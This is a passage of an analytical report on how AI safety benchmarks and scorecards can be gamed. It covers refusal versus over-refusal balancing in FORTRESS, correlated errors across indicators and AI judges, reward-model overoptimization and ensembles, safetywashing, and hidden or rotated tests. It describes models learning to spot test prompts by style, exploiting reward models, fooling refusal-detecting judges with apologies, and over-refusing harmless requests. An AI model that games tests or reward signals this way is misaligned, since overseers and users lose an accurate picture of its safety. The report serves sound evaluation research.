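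Comparing both scores also helps to explain why a developer's newer model differs from its older one. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over-refusal fell by 17 points and risk rose by 25, which suggests that the newer model was more willing to answer in general. The risk score alone would have shown only a decline in safety. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, risk fell by 14 points and over-refusal rose by less than one. Refusing more often across the board could hardly produce that result, so the newer model had probably become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on this test.

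The harmless half of FORTRESS may be too easy to provide much balance. Testers wrote the harmful prompts by trying them on existing models until they found ones that worked, but the harmless counterparts are often simple historical or educational questions. On the leaderboard, 22 of the 26 models refuse fewer than 6% of the harmless prompts. If over-refusal and risk are weighted equally, over-refusal can separate those 22 models by at most 2.6 points, while risk separates them by up to 28. A developer could make its model considerably more cautious before its over-refusal score got much worse.

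### How a model could do well on both halves without being safer

A balancing metric blocks the easiest way to game a test, so developers who want a better score will look for the next easiest. For refusal tests, that is to train the model to recognise whether a prompt comes from the refusal half of the test or the over-refusal half.

Both halves may be easy to game when the harmful and harmless prompts differ in style. In the robbery example, the harmful prompt has 51 words and its counterpart has 20. Prompts meant to get around safeguards often contain elaborate stories or unusual instructions, while harmless ones tend to be direct. A model that learned to refuse long, elaborate requests and answer short, plain ones could score better on both halves. But it would still answer a short, plain request for something dangerous and refuse a novelist who explained a plot in detail.

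Leaked test pairs also raise both halves of the score. If a model that refuses 80% of new harmful requests and answers 70% of new harmless ones has learned the right responses to half of the test pairs, its equally weighted score rises from 75 to 87.5. Evaluators can use a balancing metric to detect when a developer trades one kind of error for the other, but not when it trains the model on the right response to every item.

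To find out how much of a gain is real, researchers could train a model on both halves of a public test and then evaluate it on new pairs written by different authors. The new pairs should include long harmless requests and short harmful ones, so that the model cannot tell them apart by style.

Scale AI's data allow a rough version of this check for later models. The leaderboard adds about 510 private prompts to the 500 public ones. Comparing its scores with those in the original paper gives an estimate of the scores on the private prompts alone.

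| Model | Risk score on public prompts | Estimated risk score on private prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | about 12 |
| o1 | 21.7 | about 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | about 71 |

These three models came out before the public prompts appeared, so none of them could have trained on those prompts. The public prompts seem to be slightly harder. If a later model did clearly better on the public prompts than on the private ones, contamination or tuning would be a likely explanation.

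FORTRESS penalises dangerous details in one half and refusals in the other, so a model could also get close to a perfect score on both by replying to every prompt with a few vague, polite sentences. Those replies would be useless to attackers and everyone else, but the over-refusal score would miss this because over-refusal is only a proxy for unhelpfulness. To detect the problem, evaluators would have to check whether answers to harmless prompts are correct and complete, which takes more work than checking whether the model refused.

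The automated judges are another weak point. Knight and colleagues note that early tests detected refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "sorry", although a model may apologise and then give the dangerous instructions. If one such judge scored both refusal and over-refusal, a developer could get full marks on both by training its model to apologise before answering harmful requests and to answer harmless ones normally.

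FORTRESS uses a panel of o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the harmful half by majority vote, and GPT-4o-mini to check the harmless half for refusals. All four models are also on the leaderboard, so each helps grade its own replies as well as other models'. The results show no obvious favouritism, since o3 ranks second of 26 but the other three are much further down. Still, a developer that knows which models are on the panel can test in advance which replies they accept.

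### Harms without a natural counterpart

Balancing metrics work best when a developer can game an indicator by overdoing a desirable behavior. Refusing is good up to a point, so evaluators can measure refusals that go beyond it. The same applies to some of the harms that Artificial Analysis left for later. A developer can reduce flattery by making its model disagree with everyone, which evaluators could detect by counting how often the model disputes correct statements. An agent that asks for permission before every step will never exceed its authority, so a test of whether agents stay within scope must also count unnecessary requests for permission.

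Other indicators are easier to fake than to overdo. A company can claim that it protects its models against theft, or publish a whistleblowing policy that it ignores, without making any other metric worse. Real protection against theft has drawbacks, such as slowing engineers down, but measuring them would not help, because a company that only pretended to protect its models would have the fewest drawbacks and look the most efficient. An inspector who tries to copy the model's weights, or interviews employees about what happened when they complained, would provide better evidence than any balancing metric.

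## Whether more indicators make gaming harder

A publisher can add a balancing metric only for a trick that it has foreseen. Many people therefore recommend a more general defence, which is to publish so many indicators that no single trick is worth much. The recommendation depends on four premises:

1. Developers have to game each indicator separately, so the cost of gaming grows with the number of indicators.
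2. The indicators' errors are largely independent, so when one indicator is wrong, others usually show it.
3. Readers look at all the indicators before they act.
4. Nobody can quietly drop an indicator that has become embarrassing.

Passing several tests is much stronger evidence of safety than passing one if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose half of all models are safe, and that a safe model passes any one test 90% of the time and an unsafe model 30% of the time. A model that passes one test then has a 75% chance of being safe. If it passes five tests with independent errors, the chance rises to 99.6%. But if the five tests always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 75%.

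Adding independent tests also makes a safe model more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test, it passes all five only 59% of the time and would pass all 37 only 2% of the time. A publisher with a long list therefore can't require a pass on every test unless each one is very accurate. It has to lower its requirements or let good results offset bad ones, and developers can exploit either.

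### Metrics pluralism

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that more indicators make gaming harder. Part of its answer to Goodhart's law is metrics pluralism, the use of "multiple mutually constraining measures" that each cover one dimension of a system. The paper also rejects unified scores, even those built from many indicators, because a single number hides the trade-offs between dimensions and makes readers overconfident.

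Their main example is software that screens job applicants. One metric checks whether the software picks suitable candidates, another whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it still performs well on different subsets of the data. These goals often conflict, so a vendor that sacrifices one for another will usually score worse on at least one metric.

This example supports using opposed metrics more than it supports using many metrics. Gasser and colleagues claim that trade-offs are inevitable because gains in one area do not reliably predict performance in another, but unrelated measures need not trade off. A developer can raise one without affecting the other, so neither constrains the other. They also cite NIST's six categories for monitoring AI systems after release, which include security, compliance and human factors. A company could tidy up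 its compliance records without doing worse on the other five. Even the hiring metrics constrain only some kinds of gaming, since a vendor could improve its results on every metric by training its software on the applicant files used in the test.

Gasser and colleagues are more persuasive about independence, which they illustrate with the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA launched it in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by just over two microns. Tests before launch had wrongly indicated that the shape was correct, because the testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check. More readings from the same instruments would have repeated the error.

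### What 37 indicators are worth

Statisticians can put a number on this problem. Suppose *k* indicators all measure the same target property, each with an error of variance *σ*², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *k* variances of *σ*² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rσ*². Dividing the total by *k*² gives the error variance of the mean:

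error variance of the mean = *σ*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

As the list grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but *r* stays. The mean of *k* independent indicators would have an error variance of *σ*²/*k*, so we can work out how many independent indicators would be as accurate as the correlated ones:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Indicators | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
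|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 37 | 37 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the errors of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index had a correlation of 0.5, the indicators would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that number above two. The 0.5 is only illustrative, because *r* for that index is unknown and its indicators cover different practices. The formula is exact only if all the errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes when applying it to a panel of AI judges.

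The earlier example of 20 candidate models can illustrate how correlated errors affect a ranking. True safety and each indicator's error again have a variance of 1, and a buyer picks the model with the highest mean indicator score.

| Scorecard | Average top score | Expected true safety of the winner | Part of the score due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 indicator | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 37 indicators, *r* = 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.52 | 0.78 |
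| 37 indicators, *r* = 0 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 0.05 |

A long list of correlated indicators is still better than one indicator, but most of the possible gain is missing.

These figures apply only if nobody is gaming the scores, and gaming can make the errors correlated. Suppose the 37 errors start out independent. Developers then train their models on the style that all the tests share, which adds an error common to every indicator that differs between models with a variance of 1. The correlation between the errors rises from 0 to 0.5, and the error variance of the mean becomes 38 times as large. A publisher who measured *r* before developers started gaming the scorecard, and still relied on that value afterwards, would be much too confident in the scorecard.

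### Why agreement between indicators proves little

A publisher can't find *r* from the correlations between a scorecard's columns alone, because those correlations reflect shared truth as well as shared errors. Two good tests of the same property should agree. In the 20-model example, the scores of any two indicators would correlate at 0.5 even if their errors were completely independent.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can separate a model's true quality from an error shared by every judge. If the model's true quality were ten points higher and every judge's error on it ten points lower, the scores would be the same. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that differ from judge to judge, which averaging would mostly cancel anyway.

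An evaluator therefore needs an outside standard, and a single stronger AI judge is a poor one. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes by such a judge look exactly like an error shared by all the other judges. They suggest using two different kinds of standard, such as software that checks an answer exactly and a judge from outside the panel. Exact checks can cover a few items on a safety scorecard, such as whether an agent deleted a file, but not most of them.

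In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The outside standard was unusually good because a hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

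The majority vote of all nine judge models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

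Kohli chose to include many pairs that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that a narrow human majority rejected. But the effective number of independent judges was also about 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to explain the whole result. If the three AI judges that score harmful answers in FORTRESS were as correlated as Kohli's, they would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

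### One change that raises many scores

Errors can be independent before anyone games a scorecard and gaming can still be cheap, if a single change raises many indicators at once. Suppose a scorecard averages *k* indicators, and each unit of effort on some trick raises *m* of them by one point. Then:

effort needed to raise the average by one point = *k*/*m*

If a trick works on only one of 37 indicators, the developer needs 37 units of effort. If it works on 18, the developer needs about two. Doubling the list doesn't make gaming harder if the trick also works on about half of the new indicators. Any indicators the trick lowers are subtracted from *m*, so a trick that lowers as many as it raises gains the developer nothing.

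The best-known study of such a change is *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how far safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and extracted the first principal component, the single weighted combination that captures the most variation between the models. Each model's value on this component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation, served as its capability score. They then computed the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the models, between capability and each safety benchmark. In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer result.

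| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in a conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
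| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, see a group of safety scores rise, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If the company built the larger model for reasons other than raising the scores, the rise isn't metric gaming, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

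The finding has several weaknesses. The figure of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included MT-Bench, the Chatbot Arena and GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, because researchers use them in work on alignment and on supervising advanced AI, but few buyers would read a science exam score as a safety score. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Such a wide range of ability tends to produce high correlations, which would probably be lower among leading models of similar capability. The low correlations are also imprecise because the sample had only 26 models, many of them related, so a value of −0.31 is compatible with no relationship.

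A more basic objection is that a score can follow capability and still reflect real safety. If a more capable chatbot gives fewer wrong drug doses, it is safer for a hospital's patients. Ren and colleagues ask whether safety research contributes anything beyond what larger models would bring anyway. That matters to research funders, but a hospital has no reason to care where the improvement came from. The hospital should still be concerned that the larger model may also know more about biological weapons.

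The models in the study are now at least two years old. In their 2026 survey, Ulurmak and Kurban still describe the relationship between capability and robust safety as poorly characterised, because developers use different protocols, judges and numbers of attempts. They recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and governance separately instead of merging them into one safety score.

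The negative correlations in Ren and colleagues' results are the useful ones for choosing indicators. On a scorecard made up of ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, a larger model would tend to score better on all three. If the sycophancy test and the biosecurity part of WMDP replaced two of them, the scorecard would still have three indicators, but a larger model would tend to score better on one and worse on two.

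### Several reward models instead of one

Researchers have tested the argument for many indicators most directly in chatbot training, where they can train a chatbot against several imperfect scores and measure the result. With a single reward model, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the score keeps rising after answer quality has begun to fall. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models.

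Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. As in Gao's experiments, a much larger "gold" model stood in for human judgement. In one version they mislabelled a quarter of the training examples, roughly the rate at which people disagree. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

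When the chatbot picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules eliminated the fall in quality. Averaging the scores did not eliminate it when labels were noisy, because one reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average. All three rules improved the final result over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules reduced the fall but needed a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the chatbot's answers worse. In most cases, adding a fifth reward model to four helped little.

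These are good results for ensembles, but the set-up made them easier to get. The gold model defined true quality, so the experiment could detect only mistakes that the gold model did not share. If the gold model overrated padded answers, the five reward models could learn to do the same from its labels, and this would not have been recorded as an error.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from real people and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers built two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the final stage of training. In the other, the members also came from separate pretraining runs, which made them more diverse. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one.

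| Used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The more diverse ensemble cut the share of lost comparisons by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. Both ensembles had five members, so the difference came from diversity rather than size.

Some faults survived even in the diverse ensemble because all its members rewarded them. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists. Only about 8% of answers in the human preference data did, and the preferred and rejected answers there used lists equally often. Summaries doubled in length and copied far more from the original text. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and lost many of their numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain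 fewer claims that can be wrong. The researchers suggest that all the members scored unfamiliar kinds of answers by extending the same patterns from their training data, so their scores did not diverge where a warning was most needed.

Later work has mostly made ensembles cheaper or more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs whose members share most of their parameters, and work that stresses diverse reward signals. Sharing parameters saves money but could easily bring back the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Safety tests can also share parts. For example, a gain on HarmBench also raises the HELM Safety score and can affect the Future of Life Institute's grades.

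### Limits on how far each score can count

The reward models in an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing. Scorecards more often combine measures of different things, a case that Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a real person's reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other automated measures of text to represent true quality.

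As training raised either reward, true quality first rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the proxy point. The best combination of the two rewards was not the pair of proxy points found separately, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards. The level at which one score stops being a good guide therefore depends on what else the developer is optimising, so a publisher that adds an indicator may make its existing thresholds wrong.

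Moskovitz and colleagues propose to stop rewarding each measure once it reaches its proxy point. Instead of using fixed weights, training adjusts them automatically. A reward's weight rises while the chatbot is below the proxy point and falls when it is above. In one version, the chatbot has to reach both proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model. They report that the method kept each reward in its useful range and improved true quality.

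The equivalent on a scorecard would be to give no extra credit for refusal rates above, say, 98%. Such a cap removes the incentive to push a score to an extreme, which remains under a weighted average. But Moskovitz and colleagues could find the turning points only because they had a measure of true quality to check against, and scorecard publishers generally lack one. Their experiment was also small, with two rewards and one kind of conversation.

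Later studies leave that gap open. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a comparison, but with only one reward model, so it doesn't test what happens when several interact. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for several rewards and studies whether training settles on a solution, but a chatbot can meet every minimum and still be unsafe if the reward models all miss the same problem.

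### More results to choose from

The argument also depends on readers looking at every indicator. A longer list makes this less likely and gives companies more results to choose from when they advertise. Suppose nine companies are equally safe, and chance alone decides which comes first on each indicator. On a scorecard with five independent indicators, a given company has a 45% chance of coming first on at least one. With 37, the chance is 99%, so almost every company could truthfully advertise a first place.

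Reporting only the best few results also raises the average more when there are more results to choose from. In the earlier example of a model that averages 80% across its benchmarks, the best three of ten averaged about 88.5%. The best three of 37 would average about 94%.

A company can more easily find an indicator on which it ranks first, and advertise that one, when the indicators are independent. If all 37 rose and fell together, the same company would lead on every indicator, and the other eight would have no first place to advertise. Although independent errors protect a reader who looks at all the indicators, they help a company whose readers see only the press release.

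Companies can also choose which results to report from a single benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and questions with clear answers as a comparison. Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the clear questions and −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous ones. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the clear questions as a safety metric, a use BBQ's creators had not intended. A reader who saw only those results could easily think that larger models were less biased.

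Developers can also game a score through their choice of judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A developer could therefore try several panels and report the most favourable verdict as the combined view of several judges.

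A publisher's staff also have less time for each item on a longer list. Suppose they have 370 hours to check one company, and each hour spent on a faked item has a 5% chance of exposing it. With ten indicators, they have 37 hours for each and would catch a given fake 85% of the time. With 37 indicators, they have ten hours for each and would catch it 40% of the time. A long list is hard to check thoroughly even when nobody is faking, as the Stanford team found when an AI agent turned up information the team had missed for its transparency index.

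Adding indicators to a scorecard reduces how much a company gains by leaving out a bad score. If a model averages 80 on five indicators and its worst score is 40, leaving out that score raises the average to 90. With 37 indicators, it raises the average only to about 81. But readers are also less likely to notice a missing indicator in a list of 37, and a company that leaves out one unnoticed can leave out another.

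### When an added indicator raises the cost of gaming

An added indicator makes gaming harder if the easiest existing trick doesn't improve it, if it is hard to fake separately, and if it carries enough weight to affect decisions. Otherwise it mostly makes the scorecard longer. The table assumes a scorecard with one public list of bluntly worded dangerous requests, which a developer games by training its model to refuse blunt wording.

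| Added indicator | What the trick does to it | Effect on the cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Another public list of blunt requests | Raises it | None |
| A second AI judge for the same replies | Usually raises it | Little |
| Dangerous requests in slang or spread over several messages | Little or nothing | Higher, until developers train on those as well |
| Harmless requests with the same alarming words | Lowers it | Higher |
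| Whether the company has published a whistleblowing policy | Nothing | Adds one cheap task |

An indicator with independent errors adds much only if the publisher gives it enough weight. Suppose a scorecard has 37 indicators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, which makes them equivalent to 1.95 independent ones. The publisher then adds an indicator that measures the same property with an unrelated error of the same size, for example by having experts investigate a sample of real conversations. If the new indicator gets about a third of the total weight, the scorecard becomes equivalent to 2.95 independent indicators. If it gets the same weight as each of the others, the scorecard is equivalent to only 2.05, because the 37 similar indicators still hold nearly all of the weight.

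Adding an indicator can even make a scorecard easier to game. Suppose a scorecard averages four indicators, and faking one point on any of them takes five units of effort. Raising the average by one point then requires four faked points, or 20 units. The publisher adds a whistleblowing policy indicator, on which faking a point takes only one unit. Raising the new average by one point requires five faked points, which take five units if they are all on the new indicator. This works until that indicator reaches its maximum.

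## Hidden tests, rotation and outside checks

A new indicator does little to stop gaming if developers can prepare for it as easily as for the old ones. Publishers can instead limit what developers know in advance, or compare the score with evidence that nobody has had a reason to improve. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists four strategies against gaming: secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the criteria after the fact. Manheim warns that diversification, the use of several measures, fails if people can exploit them all in the same way. The other three strategies make it harder to prepare for a test, but each can seem unfair to those who take it.

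### How a hidden test works

MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret in AILuminate, the benchmark behind its safety grades for chatbots. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. MLCommons says each test has 12,000 prompts per language. Developers can use the practice prompts to look for weaknesses. MLCommons runs the official test itself and uses private software to judge the replies. Developers may publish official results under the MLCommons name, but MLCommons' *Technical Users* forbids this for results from the online practice test.

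Readers cannot inspect the hidden prompts, so they have to trust several parties. MLCommons must choose prompts that represent the hazards fairly, and must not show them to favoured companies. The suppliers must not sell similar prompts as training data. Developers must not keep copies. This last condition is the hardest to enforce, because a closed model runs on its developer's computers and evaluators have to send every hidden prompt there. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that AI tests therefore need stricter secrecy than the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A company can log an entire test, while a student remembers little of an exam paper. A contract can forbid logging, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance.

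Truong and colleagues also describe a conflict of interest at Scale AI, which runs hidden tests and prepares training data for AI companies. If the training tasks resemble the test tasks, its clients' models gain an advantage even when nobody leaks a test item.

Scores also leak information about hidden items, so a developer can raise its score without seeing any of them. Suppose a model handles 84% of dangerous requests correctly, and its developer makes a small change that is neutral overall but alters the result on 20 of 500 hidden items. The score will rise or fall slightly by chance. If the developer keeps the change only when the score rises, the first attempt adds about a third of a point on average. The gains shrink as fewer wrong answers remain, but ten attempts would add between two and three points without making the model any safer.

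Publishers can slow this down by limiting the number of attempts or by reporting only a coarse grade. Both make the test less useful to honest developers. MLCommons gives developers detailed scores after an official test, which help them find weaknesses but also reveal more about the hidden prompts than a single grade would.

Hidden tests may not stay informative for longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks and found that keeping the test data private made little difference, whereas having experts write the items helped. But only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to detect even a halving of the saturation rate, since that would mean about one saturated private test instead of two. The finding is also weak evidence about whether secrecy prevents gaming, because real improvement saturates tests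 too, whether or not they are hidden.

### Contesting a grade on a secret test

A company that gets a poor grade on a hidden test cannot see which prompts its model failed or whether the judge made mistakes. On the 2025 transparency index, companies could offer corrections and clarifications only because they knew the questions, and these raised the average score by 9.7 points.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping the items secret but publishing the design of the test, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Critics could then object that a test covers the wrong hazards, but not that a particular prompt has the wrong answer. To address such errors, the publisher could let an independent reviewer examine disputed items. It could also publish a tenth of the hidden items after each edition and replace them. For a test the size of AILuminate, that would mean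 writing 1,200 new prompts per language each time.

How much secrecy is acceptable depends on what the grade is for. Manheim says public authorities have a greater duty of fairness than private businesses. A magazine can perhaps rank chatbots on a secret test, but a regulator that bans a product based on a secret test should expect to have to show its evidence.

### Random draws and late criteria

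Randomisation works well for choosing test items. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 items and draws 500 for each edition. A developer obtains all 500 items from the last edition and trains its model to answer them correctly. On average, only 25 of them will appear in the next edition, so a model that handles 84% of unfamiliar items correctly would score 84.8%, compared with 100% if the publisher had reused the same 500 items. The protection weakens as more items are used. After ten editions, about 40% of the pool will have appeared at least once, and a developer that had collected them all could expect a score of about 90%.

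Random weights are less reliable. In the earlier example, the developer had ten units of effort, and a point took one unit on the first indicator and five on the second. Suppose a coin toss now decides which indicator counts. The developer gains 5 points on average by putting all its effort into the first and only 1 by putting it all into the second, so if it cares about the average result, it will still ignore the second.

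The coin toss changes this only if the developer dislikes risk. Truong and colleagues cite Ederer and colleagues (2018), who showed that random weights can beat the best transparent scheme when the person being judged dislikes risk and knows more than the judge about which measure is easier to improve. A company that needs a pass to launch its main product may fit that description, while one that only wants good publicity may not.

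Criteria chosen after the fact are even harder to game, because nobody can prepare for a choice the publisher has not yet made. The Future of Life Institute's index partly works this way, because its reviewers choose their own weights within a domain. If a company produces a lot of paperwork to score well on an easy indicator, a reviewer can give that indicator little weight.

The same freedom lets a biased reviewer favour a company and leaves companies unsure what to improve. Manheim suggests limiting judges to dropping or reweighting items on a list announced beforehand, and giving the choice to an uninvolved third party. Judges could also commit in advance to a random procedure, so they can't pick weights that suit their friends.

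### Changing indicators without losing the trend

Secret items eventually become known, so Manheim considers secrecy most useful when evaluators use a test once and then change it. But a scorecard that changes every year cannot show whether anyone has improved. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable, which makes companies easier to track across editions but also lets them know what the next edition will cover. The transparency index kept only 9 of its 100 indicators in 2025, so its results are very hard to compare with those from 2024.

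A publisher can get most of both benefits by scoring the old and new indicators side by side for one edition. The following invented example uses the same companies throughout.

| Edition | Average on old indicators | Average on new indicators |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58 | not scored |
| Second | 55 | 44 |
| Third | not scored | 48 |

The overlap lets readers separate the two causes of the fall from 58 to 44 in the second edition. The companies lost 3 points on the old indicators, and the other 11 points come from the change of indicators. The companies then gained 4 points, so if a point is worth about as much on both lists, they ended slightly above where they began.

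The overlap would have required the Stanford team to score 191 indicators per company in 2025 instead of 100. Scoring a random sample of the old indicators for returning companies only would have taken much less work and still given a rough answer. Even then, readers could not tell whether the new questions were harder or shallow answers had come to score well on the old ones, and the same is true of the actual fall in scores in 2025.

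### Comparing known items with fresh ones

For tests of models, evaluators can look for that kind of decay by giving a model familiar and unfamiliar items of the same kind. Suppose a model correctly refuses 97% of 500 dangerous requests from a test that developers have known for a year, but only 84% of 500 newly written ones. The gap is 13 points. Its standard error, the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance, is:

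√(0.97 × 0.03/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

If the items are independent, the gap is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a credible explanation. If each set instead consisted of 50 groups of ten nearly identical requests, it would effectively contain only 50 items, and the same gap would be 2.3 standard errors.

If the items are independent, the 13-point drop shows that the 97% is a poor guide to how the model handles the new requests. The cause could be leaked items, training on their style or harder new items. Evaluators can test the last explanation with a model finished before the known items came out. If that model scores 80% on the known items and 77% on the fresh ones, about 3 of the 13 points probably reflect harder items. The other 10 don't prove that anyone cheated, because leaks are often accidental.

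The 84% figure is also not the model's true refusal rate in ordinary use. Even identical scores on both sets would not prove that the score was sound, because the model may recognise both sets as tests.

AILuminate suits this check well because its practice and official prompts come from the same pool. If MLCommons split them at random, neither half should be noticeably harder. With 12,000 independent prompts in each half and the refusal rates above, a one-percentage-point gap would be nearly three standard errors. Evaluators would have to judge both halves with the same software, which they could do by using the online version of the practice test.

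Truong and colleagues recall a well-known case of such a gap in capability testing, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones. All 20 were among the site's easiest. Such a split would almost never happen by chance. Memorisation is the most likely explanation, though nobody had shown that the two sets were equally difficult.

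The check works best when developers gain nothing from a good fresh score. The publisher can leave that score out of the grade and use each fresh set only once. Manheim compares this kind of measurement to car engine noise, which rarely identifies a fault but is very good at revealing that there is one. Keeping such a measure free of rewards can be hard. Researchers developed the phonics check for six-year-olds in English schools to find children at risk of reading difficulties, but according to Manheim, officials soon used it to grade teachers and schools. If journalists began ranking developers by the gap between their scores on known and fresh items, a developer could shrink its gap by doing worse on the known ones.

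### Warning signs and expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies to check routinely whether their metrics still track what they were meant to. They name four warning signs:

- a benchmark suddenly becomes saturated;
- the scores of the best systems move closer together;
- scores improve but results in the real world do not;
- there is evidence that test items have entered the training data.

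The first two can also result from real progress, so they are reasons to investigate rather than proof of gaming. Gasser and colleagues give no thresholds. Akhtar and colleagues offer a way to measure the second sign. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get *R*, and then calculate:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index approaches 1 as the top five models become indistinguishable. Its value depends heavily on how the formula weights test length. Akhtar and colleagues count only the square root of the number of items, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. On a 400-item test where the top model scores 98% and the fifth 96%, this gives an index of 0.87, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 400 items gives 0.06, which is low. When they counted all the items in each of their 60 benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only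 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band on the five-band scale. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks, or for following one over time, than for automatically replacing a benchmark when it reaches a fixed value.

Gasser and colleagues also want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, under which a benchmark lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. This shifts the burden of proof, because today a stale indicator tends to stay on a scorecard until a critic shows that it is misleading, which is hard without access to the test items. However, an expiry date may end a useful series of results. A publisher that reviews its own benchmark also has an interest in renewing it, which is presumably why Gasser and colleagues call for independent reviews as well.

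They point to US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI-enabled medical devices as a model. It calls for a plan, written in advance, for how a system will change and how each change will be validated. A scorecard's publisher could likewise announce in advance what would lead it to replace an indicator. Readers could then tell whether it had dropped a test because the test was uninformative or because the results embarrassed someone.

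### What outcome data can check

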